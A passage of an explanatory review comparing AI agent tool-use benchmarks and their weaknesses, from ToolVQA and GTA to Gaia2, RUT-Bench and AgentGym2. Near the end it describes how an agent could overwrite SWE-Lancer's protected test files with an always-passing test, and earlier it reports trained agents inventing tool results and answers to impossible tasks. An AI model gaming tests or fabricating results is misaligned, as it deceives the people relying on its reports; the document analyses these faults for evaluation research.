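Training Qwen3-VL-8B on ToolVQA's tool chains greatly raised its score on ToolVQA's test questions, but the model may partly have learned patterns specific to ToolVQA instead of getting better at using tools. If a model has learned only one benchmark's patterns, it should do badly when the requests or tools change, and its score on that benchmark overstates its ability.

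An out-of-distribution test checks for this with tasks or tools that differ from those in the training data. How much the test reveals depends on how large those differences are. A model trained on the soda question would do almost as well on a photo of another drink. It might do worse on a photo of a train ticket, and worse still if the search tool also had a new name and different arguments.

### LLaVA-7B before and after training

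Yin and colleagues trained LLaVA-7B, a small open model that accepts images, on ToolVQA's 21,105 training questions. The model learned to predict each tool call in a chain and then the final answer. Using tools, its score on the ToolVQA test rose from 1.2% to 18.8%, about the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo's 18.4%.

The starting score of 1.2% makes the gain look larger than it was. Before training, all 9,684 of LLaVA's tool calls failed. It already scored 8.6% without tools, so training added about 10 points to that. A version trained without the tool chains scored 8.0%, which suggests that the gain came from using tools and not just from learning what ToolVQA's answers look like.

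The researchers then tried the trained model on five other benchmarks:

| Test | Subject | LLaVA-7B before | LLaVA-7B after | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | Text in images | 41.2% | 47.0% | 36.3% |
| TallyQA | Counting objects | 60.1% | 64.3% | 61.0% |
| InfoSeek | Facts about things in images | 5.2% | 13.8% | 11.3% |
| GTA | Tasks with several tools | 12.1% | 33.3% | 23.6% |
| TEMPLAMA | Facts that change over time, in text | 3.1% | 21.4% | 33.7% |

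LLaVA improved on all five. Yin and colleagues write in their abstract that it also beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on all five, but in their results it won on four and lost by 12 points on TEMPLAMA. They suggest that GPT-3.5 may have seen similar data in training.

LLaVA's wins over GPT-3.5 are weaker evidence than its gains from training. Before training, LLaVA was already ahead of GPT-3.5 on TextVQA and within a point of it on TallyQA. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also dated by the time ToolVQA came out in August 2025, since OpenAI released it in 2023. On GTA, the trained LLaVA scored lower than GPT-4 had in 2024, and lower than Qwen3.5-9B did without special training in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

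#### How much could be luck

GTA has only 172 tasks with text answers, so the 9.7-point lead over GPT-3.5 is uncertain. Treating each answer as right or wrong and the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.333 × 0.667 / 172 + 0.236 × 0.764 / 172) ≈ 0.048

The standard error is 4.8 percentage points, so the lead is about two standard errors, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 19 points. LLaVA's own gain of 21 points is nearly five standard errors and is very unlikely to be luck.

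Yin and colleagues drew 1,000 questions from each of the larger image benchmarks. By the same calculation, the leads over GPT-3.5 on TallyQA and InfoSeek are each less than two standard errors. The TEMPLAMA scores match 3, 21 and 33 correct answers out of 98, so this test probably used far fewer questions. The loss there is only about two standard errors.

GPT-3.5's GTA score is the same as the one Wang and colleagues published in 2024, so Yin and colleagues probably copied it. If the trained LLaVA used ToolVQA's GPT-4o-based tools on GTA, better tools may explain part of its lead.

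### How new the unseen tools were

All ten of ToolVQA's tools have a counterpart in GTA, although Yin and colleagues describe GTA and TEMPLAMA as tests with unseen tools. GTA adds only four tools: one writes text on an image, one changes an image's style, one reads written formulas and one solves equations. The first two produce images, and GTA's main score leaves out tasks that ask for an image. The formula reader and equation solver are therefore probably the only new tools in the tasks that count toward that score.

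The familiar tools also look much the same in both collections. Yin and colleagues took theirs from AgentLego, an open-source toolkit, and ran them in Lagent, the scaffold that Wang and colleagues used. GTA's tools seem to come from AgentLego too. The tool that describes images is called "ImageDescription" both in the training example about the soda and in GTA, so LLaVA could reuse some calls exactly as it had learned them.

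TEMPLAMA may not require new tools either. The obvious way to look up who held a certain job in a certain year is a web search, which LLaVA was trained to do.

The GTA result is still useful, because people wrote GTA's requests, whereas GPT-4o wrote most of ToolVQA's. LLaVA evidently learned something that helps with human-written requests when most of the tools are familiar. Yin and colleagues could have tested whether it can learn a new tool from its description by separately scoring the tasks that need the formula reader or equation solver.

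### What the training improved

Training improved the form of the tool calls and the choice of tools more than it improved arguments or final answers. Agent-FLAN, the format-trained version of Llama 2 7B that Wang and colleagues tested on GTA, shows the same pattern.

| Score | LLaVA-7B on ToolVQA, before and after | Llama 2 7B and Agent-FLAN on GTA |
|---|---|---|
| Steps without an error | 16.4% → 86.6% | 30.9% → 71.6% |
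| Right tool | 9.4% → 61.6% | 16.3% → 41.1% |
| Right arguments | 0% → 39.3% | 0.4% → 6.8% |
| Right answer, given all correct earlier steps | 0% → 30.9% | 47.7% → 52.9% |
| Right answer, doing the whole task | 1.2% → 18.8% | 4.0% → 6.5% |

Yin and colleagues argue that a model can learn formats and tool choices by memorising patterns, because sensible tool combinations are limited. To write a good tool argument or final answer, it has to understand what the last tool returned, which is different every time. Most of the 100 errors they sorted from the trained model involved arguments or final answers. In one, the model left the word "age" out of a search, and in another it copied the wrong number from a tool's reply.

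They conclude that training made little progress on these weaker skills. That seems too harsh for tool arguments, where the trained LLaVA got 39% right, compared with 20% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 25% for GPT-4o without a direct view of the image. At the last step, stating the answer from a complete chain, LLaVA was right only 31% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. This may be why LLaVA finished no more tasks than GPT-3.5 despite writing better tool calls.

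Agent-FLAN shows that getting the form of a tool call right does little by itself to improve answers. The model chose the right tool two and a half times as often as Llama 2, but it answered only about four more questions correctly out of 172, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of its arguments were still in invalid JSON, and it sometimes drew the wrong answer from correct results.

LLaVA gained 21 points on GTA from training on ToolVQA, while Llama 2 gained 2.5 from Agent-FLAN's more general training. The comparison is rough because LLaVA can see images and may have had better tools, but it suggests that much of LLaVA's gain came from practice with nearly the same tools as GTA's.

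### Training on generated requests and documents

MM-Traj, the older set of about 20,000 generated tasks, is more synthetic than ToolVQA. In *Multi-modal Agent Tuning*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, write requests based on a list of tools and some human-written examples, and then decide which files each request needed. The researchers found matching images in existing datasets. For PDFs, spreadsheets and other documents, GPT-4o mini invented the contents and wrote a program to produce the file. The model then solved the tasks as an agent and checked its own work, discarding about 15% of them.

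Gao and colleagues trained two small open models to imitate the thoughts and code in these solutions. They tested them on GTA and on GAIA's public questions, both written by people:

| Model | GTA | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-8.5B, before and after | 34.0% → 52.6% | 7.3% → 15.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, before and after | 42.3% → 53.8% | 9.7% → 17.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.7% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4o | 57.1% | 33.4% |

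The gains are smaller than the 20% that Gao and colleagues claim in their abstract, but training on generated data clearly helped the models answer human-written questions. MiniCPM's score on GTA also rose with more data, from 43.6% after training on 6,000 tasks to 48.1% after 12,000 and 52.6% after 20,000, with no sign of levelling off.

On GTA, training closed three-quarters of the gap between Qwen2-VL and GPT-4o mini, whose solutions Qwen2-VL had imitated. On GAIA, training closed less than half the gap, raising the number of public questions Qwen2-VL answered correctly from 16 to 28 out of 165. GAIA's questions usually take more steps, and models that have learned to write valid tool calls may still fail to plan a long search.

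As with ToolVQA, part of the gain came from fewer faulty calls. The share of Qwen2-VL's code that ran without errors on GTA rose from 65% to 84%.

The tools were familiar because Gao and colleagues gave the models the same set in training and testing, instead of GTA's 14 tools. One of these tools sends an image and a question to GPT-4o mini, so for the soda question, the small model could send the photo with a question about the brand. Training may have improved when the model calls this tool and how it words the question, without improving its own ability to read labels.

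#### Poor tests can be good training data

Faults that make a test's scores unreliable, such as wrong reference answers, may do little harm in training. If 10% of training examples are wrong, the model still trains on nine good examples for every bad one. Gao and colleagues didn't train on the final answers at all, which limited the harm a wrong one could do.

Other synthetic features can also be useful in training even when they make a test too easy. A request that names the search tool makes a test of planning too easy, but a model trained on it still learns how to write a search. A generated PDF may be too tidy to test whether an agent can find a figure in a messy report, but the agent can learn from it how to open a PDF.

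Gao and colleagues also trained MiniCPM on data that had not gone through the automatic quality checks. This version answered four fewer GTA questions and three fewer GAIA questions correctly, but differences this small could be due to chance. The result fits the idea that some bad examples do little harm in training, although the checks had removed only a small part of the data.

ToolVQA's real photos and MM-Traj's generated files both led to higher GTA scores, but with different models, tools and scaffolds, so these results don't show that generated documents are as good for training as real ones. A fair comparison would require training the same model on equal amounts of each.

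### Learning from failed calls

A fault does more harm in training when all the examples share it. MM-Traj's chains mostly show calls that work, so a model that imitates them gets little practice recovering from errors. To address this, *ReGRPO* (June 2026) took correct steps from MM-Traj and made each one slightly wrong, for instance by changing a file name or choosing an unsuitable tool. GPT-4o then wrote a short diagnosis with the type of error, the evidence for it and a plan to fix it, and the model learned to produce both the diagnosis and the corrected call.

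In one example, the user asks how many calories are in a smoothie. The faulty call queries the image tool about the fruit and utensils on the table, and the tool accurately describes a cutting board and a sliced banana. The tool returns no error message, so the model has to detect that the reply leaves out the smoothie and call it again.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes the successful ones more likely. They compared five attempts at a time and rewarded those that beat the group's average, with a small penalty for long diagnoses. All versions in the table use Qwen2-VL-7B with MM-Traj's tools.

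| Training | GTA | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| MM-Traj | 53.8% | 17.0% |
| Diagnosed mistakes | 58.6% | 19.0% |
| MM-Traj and reinforcement learning | 64.5% | 18.9% |
| Diagnosed mistakes and reinforcement learning | 67.7% | 23.4% |

On GTA, reinforcement learning alone produced most of the gain. On GAIA, the diagnoses seem to matter more, but the figures are inconsistent. The third version's reported total is 18.9%, while its published scores on GAIA's three levels imply about 21.9%. If the level scores are right, the diagnoses added only slightly more than one point on GAIA.

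The paper also gives two different accounts of how the failures were produced. In the main text, the researchers write that they ran each faulty call to get a real result, but according to the appendix, GPT-4o wrote the failed results in the style of each tool. If the appendix is right, the model practised on simulated failures and still did better with deployed tools, which is another case where synthetic material works for training.

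#### How a small model outscored GPT-5

This small model scored 67.7% on GTA, compared with 60.9% for GPT-5 in March 2026 in what was probably a similar set-up. It also beat the leading models tested in GTA-2, which scored below 50% on the same tasks. These scores don't show that it is the better agent.

The scaffold and its tools probably explain much of the gap with GTA-2, and much of GPT-5's higher score too. In Gao and colleagues' set-up, agents act by writing code and can ask the image tool questions.

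Differences in scoring explain less. Gao and colleagues seem to have left out GTA's 16 open-ended questions, because their reported scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 156. GPT-4o got 89 of the 156 right. Even if it had scored zero on the other 16, its total would have been 51.7%, still 10 points above its original result.

*ReGRPO* may also use a more lenient grader than GTA's, since it describes checking answers for required terms but doesn't mention forbidden ones. One task is to choose a salad and a sandwich that together cost no more than 10.9 yuan, and the answer must include "Garden Green Salad" and "Toast". If the grader checked only for those terms, an agent that picked the salad and Garlic Toast would pass, even though they cost 11.9 yuan. GTA's own grader could catch this with its list of forbidden terms.

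The small model also had an advantage over GPT-5 because the researchers had trained it on these tools and this format for calling them. On GAIA, the small model scored 23.4% with the same tools, while GPT-4o scored 33.4% without special training. The small model's lead on GTA did not carry over to a different kind of question.

### Changing the tools after training

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, tested what happens when the tools change. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 6,050 questions about places in Beijing, with 12 simulated tools for tasks such as finding a place by its phone number or calculating a ticket price. They replaced place names with random strings so that the model couldn't answer from memory. One version learned by imitating correct chains and another by reinforcement learning, and both scored nearly perfectly when nothing changed.

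The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Trained by imitation | Trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Results arrive in a new format | Little effect | Little effect |
| Random codes replace tool names | Large fall | Smaller fall |
| A tool's reply tells the agent to use another tool | Often ignored the reply and made up a result | Switched tools |
| A price tool uses a new discount | Often used the old discount | Mostly adapted |
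| Two tools must run in the opposite order | Large fall | Large fall |
| New subject, with new requests and tools | Large fall | Held up better |

The last test comes closest to using only tools the model had not seen in training. Lv and colleagues moved the model from questions about addresses to registering medical patients, which changed the requests, tools and results together. But they kept the steps, such as searching, selecting and confirming, in the same order. The version trained by reinforcement learning may have done well partly because it could reuse that order. When they reversed the order of two familiar tools, it often still followed the old order, even though the tool descriptions gave the new one.

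Stronger models may also depend on familiar tool sequences. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes a method for generating tasks with a wider range of tool sequences for τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench. Models that had almost reached the maximum score on τ²-Bench did worse on the new tasks. But the method also aims to make tasks difficult, so unfamiliar sequences may explain only part of the drop.

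#### Training a model never to give up

Training by imitation also taught the Beijing model to answer when it should have refused. Lv and colleagues broke a tool that the task required and provided no alternative. The untrained model correctly refused in 12.2% of these cases, but after imitation training it refused in only 0.2%, treating the error message as a normal result. The version trained by reinforcement learning often detected the failure but made up an answer anyway. A likely reason is that every training question had an answer, so refusing was never correct during training.

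A benchmark with only solvable tasks would not show whether a model makes up answers to impossible ones. If one in ten of a company's requests were impossible, such a model could have a perfect score on the benchmark and still make up answers to about 10% of the requests.

Lv and colleagues largely fixed the problem by adding examples with unexpected tool replies, impossible tasks and reworded tool descriptions to the training data. With these making up 30% of the data, the model refused 99.6% of the impossible tasks. Its accuracy fell by 5 points instead of 45 when a reply redirected it to another tool, and by 10 points instead of 28 when two tools swapped order.

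Each kind of training example helped mainly with the problem it resembled. Adding only impossible tasks raised refusals to 99.2%, but the model's score still fell 37 points when a reply redirected it. Adding only unexpected replies fixed the redirection problem but left refusals at 1.7%. The main exception was rewording the tool descriptions, which also helped the model cope with the reversed order. These results come from one small model and simulated tools, but they suggest that training an agent on one kind of failure may not prepare it for another.

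## Synthetic tests that are harder than realistic ones

Simulation can make a test harder as well as easier, because it lets researchers include tasks that are impractical to test with real services. Suppose a user tells an assistant to message the colleagues they are meeting today, ask who is ordering the cab, and order one if nobody replies within three minutes. Testing this with real services would require real colleagues and a paid cab ride. GAIA leaves such tasks out. In a simulation, a program can send the colleagues' replies and the cab order is only a database entry, so researchers can run the task a hundred times, change one detail and check every action.

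### Gaia2 and the simulated phone

The cab task comes from Gaia2, GAIA's successor, which Meta released in September 2025. Two of GAIA's creators, Grégoire Mialon and Thomas Scialom, also worked on it. *ARE* (2025), the paper that introduced Gaia2, explains why Meta's researchers gave up the live web. The web keeps changing, which makes results hard to reproduce, and actions that change something, such as sending an email, are difficult to study there.

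*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,120 tasks on a simulated phone with 12 apps and 101 tools. People wrote 800 of the tasks. The other 320 are harder versions of 160 of those tasks, two for each. In one version, tools fail at random and irrelevant messages arrive. In the other, the agent can use the apps only by sending instructions to other agents that run them.

People wrote the requests, but most of what the agent reads is synthetic. Llama 3.3 70B generated the contacts, emails and chats for ten phone owners, including a retired French physics professor. The contents are sometimes inconsistent; for instance, a message can mention a photo that isn't on the phone.

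The phone's clock keeps running while the model generates its output. During that time, a friend may answer by email instead of chat, or a driver may cancel. The table shows the results for the two highest-scoring models.

| Kind of task | Example | GPT-5, high reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Find the city where most of the user's friends live | 79.6% | 60.6% |
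| Execution | Add a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger | 69.2% | 62.1% |
| Ambiguity | Schedule yoga every day at 6 pm, and ask if anything conflicts | 51.9% | 27.3% |
| Adaptability | Arrange to view a property with a friend, and rebook if she prefers another time | 40.4% | 42.1% |
| Noise | Any of the other kinds, with tool failures and distractions | 35.4% | 31.2% |
| Other agents | Any of the other kinds, with an agent running each app | 17.9% | 32.5% |
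| Time | Order a cab if nobody replies within three minutes | 0.0% | 8.5% |
| Average | | 42.1% | 37.8% |

GPT-5 did best on Gaia2's search tasks, the kind most like GAIA's. Its score on them was almost twice its overall score. The kinds of task differ in other ways too, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of ambiguity or deadlines alone.

The effect of noise is easier to isolate, because the researchers took the noisy tasks from the five kinds that people wrote. GPT-5 averaged 48% on those five kinds and 35% with noise, so noise lowered its score by about 13 points if the selected tasks were typical. In Princeton's tests on GAIA, random tool failures hardly affected most models, but the software used in those tests retried failed calls.

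GPT-5 scored zero on the timed tasks mostly because it was too slow. Its score fell from 5.2% with minimal reasoning to 2.3% with low and 0% with high, because the longer it reasoned, the more deadlines it missed. When Froger and colleagues stopped the clock while the model was reasoning, it scored 34.4% on the high setting. The delay matters to a user who needs a cab, but faster servers could raise the score without any change to the model.

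Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* has GPT-5 in first place, but its newest entries date from September 2025, so it doesn't show what the best models of late 2026 can do. Froger and colleagues say an average annotator can solve every Gaia2 task, though more slowly than the models.

#### Checking actions instead of answers

Because the simulation records everything, Gaia2 can grade what an agent did as well as what it reported. The grader ignores actions that only read information, so an agent can make as many of them as it needs without penalty. It checks every action that changes something against a reference list. Details such as email addresses must match exactly, while a language model judges whether the text of a message is equivalent. The grader also checks the timing and the order of actions that depend on each other.

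Froger and colleagues compared this grader with human verdicts on 450 runs, and it agreed with 98% of them. A simpler grader, which used the same language model alone to judge the whole run, agreed with only 72%. Only 53% of the runs it passed were successes, and it missed 17% of the real successes. On these runs, it would have overstated the success rate by more than half. The settings and tasks were the same for both graders, so the inflation came entirely from grading.

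The stricter grader can make scores too low. It accepts only one set of actions, so an agent fails if it sends a message through the Messages app when the reference uses Chats. An agent that puts an event on the wrong day and then corrects itself also fails, although the user ends up with the right calendar. Failing an agent for a mistake it has corrected may be right when it is sending money, but seems harsh when it is scheduling a yoga class.

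### Conversations modelled on user logs

Annotators invented Gaia2's requests. For WildToolBench, released in April 2026, researchers at Tencent and King's College London began with logs of what users had typed. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* describes three habits they found in the logs: users combine several small jobs in one message, leave out details they mentioned earlier, and switch between giving tasks, asking questions and chatting.

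The researchers gave language models examples from the logs, and the models wrote new conversations by playing both user and assistant. The simulated users spelled out their requests too fully. After asking about the weather in Beijing, one asked "What is the weather like in Shanghai today?", which an annotator shortened to "How about Shanghai?" Nine experts worked on the data for a month. Over repeated rounds of checking, they raised the share of sound items from 62% to 100%.

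The result is 256 conversations with four tasks each. Some tasks need one tool call, some need several, and some need none. Others require the assistant to ask for a missing detail.

#### Four successes in a row

None of the 57 models completed more than 15% of the conversations. This figure sounds worse than it is, because a conversation counts only if the model gets all four tasks right. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, got 61.04% of the single tasks right. If its successes were independent, it would complete 0.6104⁴ of the conversations, or 13.9%, and it actually completed 14.45%. The same calculation works fairly well for other models:

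| Model | Single tasks | Conversations predicted | Conversations completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 61.0% | 13.9% | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.5% | 10.2% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 54.9% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| GPT-5 | 49.1% | 5.8% | 5.9% |

A model would need to get 84% of single tasks right to complete half of the conversations. Which score is more useful depends on the user. Someone who asks four loosely related questions still benefits from three good answers. Someone booking a trip may not be able to use three bookings out of four.

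Even 61% is low for everyday requests. Gemini handled 95% of the tasks that needed no tool, but only 57% of those that needed one tool call and 40% of those that needed several. It asked for missing details only 52% of the time when it should have. Models often called a tool with incomplete information instead. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

#### Missing details and changes of subject

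Models did worst when a request depended on something from much earlier in the conversation. No model got more than half of these tasks right, and most scores were between 30% and 45%. Models had less trouble with words like "it" or "there" that referred to something the user had mentioned before.

Accuracy also fell, by as much as 30% for some models, as the kind of task changed more often within a conversation. The researchers suggest that a model which has just called a tool tends to call one again, even if the user has moved on to small talk.

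The researchers describe these experiments as controlled, but the experiments compare different tasks rather than two versions of the same task. A request can refer back to something much earlier only if it comes late in the conversation, and late tasks are harder in general. Gemini got 78% of first tasks right and 50% of fourth tasks. The researchers also acknowledge that conversations with more changes contain more difficult requests. The results therefore show which situations give models trouble, but not how much of the trouble comes from the missing details or the changes themselves.

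### The same task with a difficult user

In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same and changed only the user. Their benchmark, RUT-Bench, has 234 tasks in 59 simulated settings such as healthcare, finance and travel. For each task, a language model wrote one version with a clear, cooperative user and six with users who were difficult in different ways.

| User's behaviour | GPT-5.4 | Average of five leading commercial models |
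|---|---|---|
| Clear and cooperative | 44.0% | 42.9% |
| Interrupts with unrelated requests | 41.5% | 39.3% |
| Sets conflicting conditions | 40.2% | 33.7% |
| Adds irrelevant information | 38.5% | 35.9% |
| Is impatient or hostile | 37.2% | 38.1% |
| Gives details that don't exist in the system | 35.5% | 31.8% |
| Leaves out essential details | 24.8% | 23.5% |

Leaving out details reduced task completion by far the most. When users did this, GPT-5.4 completed 45 fewer of the 234 tasks than it did with a cooperative user. With interruptions, it completed only six fewer, which could be due to chance.

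Yang and colleagues emphasise that no model reached 40% overall, but difficult users did not cause most of the failures. Even with cooperative users, the best score was only 44.9%, from Claude Opus 4.6. The overall score also gives difficult users far more weight than they have in practice. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 1,000 real conversations with chatbots, and it put 22.6% of them in one of the difficult categories. If that share of users were difficult, split evenly among the six types, GPT-5.4 would score about 42%, less than two points below its score with cooperative users. If all the difficult users left out essential details, it would score about 40%.

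The grading explains some of the low scores. An agent must leave the database in the right state and also make every essential call in an acceptable order. Among the four models that Yang and colleagues examined closely, the most common failure was making calls in the wrong order, typically by changing a record without looking it up first. A bank would rightly reject this behavior, but in other settings the user would never notice it.

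The simulated users also appear to follow a script, so an agent that asks a sensible question may get no useful reply. Yang and colleagues checked that agents could work out the missing details from the conversation, and they count stopping to ask as a weakness. Many users would prefer a question to a guess, so the 24.8% may understate how well GPT-5.4 would serve someone who can answer. A language model also wrote the difficult messages, and Yang and colleagues warn that these may not capture how people behave.

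### Imperfect requests on the live internet

Tests that use real tools can also be made harder. *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) gives agents general tools for searching, browsing, reading files and running code, and lets them use the whole internet. Its 437 tasks adapt or extend requests from sites such as GitHub, Reddit and Kaggle. In one, a user tries to identify a Japanese cartoon from memory and gets some details wrong. In another, the agent has to find the World Bank's online data service by itself and use it to forecast China's GDP.

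GPT-5 answered 46% of the questions correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 37% and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 21%. To find out what made the tasks hard, Xi and colleagues also made easier versions of some of them:

| What the easier version changes | GPT-5, easier | GPT-5, original | Gemini 2.5 Pro, easier | Gemini 2.5 Pro, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the agent information that was hidden in files | 61.7% | 49.6% | 33.3% | 18.7% |
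| Supplies the specialised tools | 53.6% | 46.8% | 33.3% | 26.9% |
| Removes the user's false memories | 48.1% | 40.7% | 27.8% | 25.0% |

Each complication lowered GPT-5's score by 7 to 12 points. Supplying the tools raised both models' scores by about 7 points, much less than explicit requests did in TRAJECT-Bench.

However, the first two comparisons may not be fair. GPT-5's 49.6% is 186 out of 375 attempts, which fits 125 tasks with three attempts each. Xi and colleagues report the 61.7% to two decimal places, and no whole number of successes out of 375 gives that exact figure. The figures for supplying tools have the same problem. So the researchers seem to have tested the easier versions on a different number of tasks. If those tasks happened to be simpler, the true effects are smaller than reported. The scores for false memories fit 36 tasks in both versions, so that comparison is sounder,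 though small.

### What a single complete request leaves out

GAIA and GTA give the agent one message that contains everything the user will ever contribute. The four newer tests each add something:

| Feature | GAIA | GTA | Gaia2 | WildToolBench | RUT-Bench | AgentGym2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing, false or conflicting details | No | No | Some tasks | Yes | Yes | Some tasks |
| Requests that rely on earlier messages | No | No | Some tasks | Yes | Some tasks | No |
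| Planned events while the agent works | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Setting | Live web | Deployed tools | Simulated phone | Simulated tools | Simulated databases | Live internet |

GAIA does not penalize an agent for never asking questions, and GTA counts asking as an error. Neither test can show whether an agent would notice that a user had given two different dates for the same flight, or whether it would change its plan if the airline cancelled that flight halfway through the booking.

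A test built from realistic material can therefore still miss the difficult parts of real use. GTA uses real photos, but its users are as cooperative as those in the easiest version of RUT-Bench. In Gaia2, the agent has to deal with a friend who changes her mind, even though the emails are invented.

### Scores distorted by the grader

A difficult simulated test can still overstate ability if its grader is too lenient. The agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks because the grader mainly checks the database, which stays unchanged when an agent correctly refuses a forbidden request. Zhu and colleagues found that it also passed 6% of the benchmark's shop tasks. An agent that recites the whole database passes 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks, because some tasks only require the reply to contain a certain word or number.

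Tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing make even respectable scores hard to interpret. If an agent scores 60% on the airline tasks and passes all of the 38% that require no action, it has passed only 35% of the rest (22 out of every 62).

The problem was worse in SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark. Its test files were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password. An agent that replaced the tests with one that always passes could score 100% without doing any of the work.

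OSWorld, a test of general computer use, had the opposite fault. Some of its tasks take place on live websites, and its grader looks for particular elements on the page. When the sites changed their layout, 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser stopped working. Zhu and colleagues report that this lowered the score of one agent, UI-TARS, by 28 percentage points on the Chrome tasks. The 13 broken tasks make up 28% of the 46, so the drop would be that large only if the agent would otherwise have passed all of them. The figure is best read as an upper limit on the fault's effect on the Chrome score, not on the score for OSWorld as a whole.

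Here, realism made the score worse. A frozen copy of the websites would have kept the grader working.

#### The audit of GAIA

Zhu and colleagues examined ten benchmarks. Seven had grading flaws, and seven had flaws in their tasks or setup. GAIA passed both checks on grading because its questions specify the answer format and most answers are hard to guess. It lost points because it doesn't fix the versions of its tools, deal with websites that limit the number of visits, or provide standard software for handling errors. It also has no program that solves every task automatically. Such a program would prove that all the tasks work.

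Two of the points GAIA received are doubtful. Zhu and colleagues gave it one for having an environment that doesn't change over time, although its agents search the live web. They took the same point away from OSWorld because it relies on live pages. They gave GAIA the other for keeping the answers from agents, but Princeton's researchers later found that agents could open copies of the answer file online. Without these points, GAIA's score for task validity would fall from 60 to 40 out of 100. The audit separately criticises GAIA for having no safeguards against leaked answers.

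Of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA reported how well a trivial method performs, in its case reading the first page of search results. A similar check on τ-bench would have revealed, before anyone published a score, which tasks a trivial method can pass.

### Whether the tests rank models alike

If realistic and simulated tests put models in the same order, a buyer could use whichever is cheaper. Several models appear in more than one of the new benchmarks:

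| Model | Gaia2 (simulated) | AgentGym2 (live internet) | WildToolBench conversations (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.1% | 46.2% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.8% | – | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 20.7% | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21.9% | 21.7% | 9.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 20.1% | 20.9% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 15.7% | 9.8% | – |
| Grok 4 | 15.7% | – | 10.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.6% | 14.0% | – |
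| GPT-4o | 7.4% | – | 11.7% |

Gaia2 and AgentGym2 rank the six models they share in roughly the same order, although Gaia2 uses a simulated phone and AgentGym2 uses the live internet. Their rank correlation is about 0.8, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones. With only six models, this is weak evidence that the tests agree. Three of the six also score within about one point of each other on AgentGym2, so the agreement mainly reflects GPT-5's lead and the low scores of the two Qwen versions. The tests may also have used different model versions or reasoning settings.

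The two simulated tests agree much less. GPT-5 leads on Gaia2 but has the lowest WildToolBench score in the table, below GPT-4o, which is last on Gaia2. This may have more to do with how each test defines success than with whether its setting is real. Gaia2 allows unlimited lookups, but on WildToolBench the tool calls should match a reference solution. Redundant calls were GPT-5's most common type of error on WildToolBench, making up 32% of the total. Some of these may have been extra checks that a user would not have minded.

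*Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* also lists τ-bench scores for ten models. Of the ten, GPT-5 has the highest τ-bench score, at 72.3%, and the lowest WildToolBench score. The rank correlation between the two tests is about −0.1, so a model's rank on one barely predicts its rank on the other. The τ-bench scores come from several sources with different setups, which would weaken any real correlation. Many WildToolBench scores are also too close to separate, since a four-point difference is only about ten conversations.

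#### Predicting success at work

Agreement between two tests would not show that either predicts success in real work, because both could miss the same things. The newer benchmarks are presented as realistic because of where their tasks came from: existing products for scheduling tasks, user logs, chatbot conversations and requests on public websites. This makes it plausible that the tasks resemble real use, but none of the four benchmarks' papers compares its scores with how often the same agents succeed for actual users.

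METR's study of software repairs comes closer, because the projects' own maintainers judged the work, but it covers only programming. A company could make a similar comparison for its own assistants by having several agents handle a few hundred past requests and asking the employees who made the requests which results they would have accepted. Comparing those acceptance rates with the agents' scores on Gaia2, GAIA or GTA would show which benchmark, if any, is a useful guide for that company.
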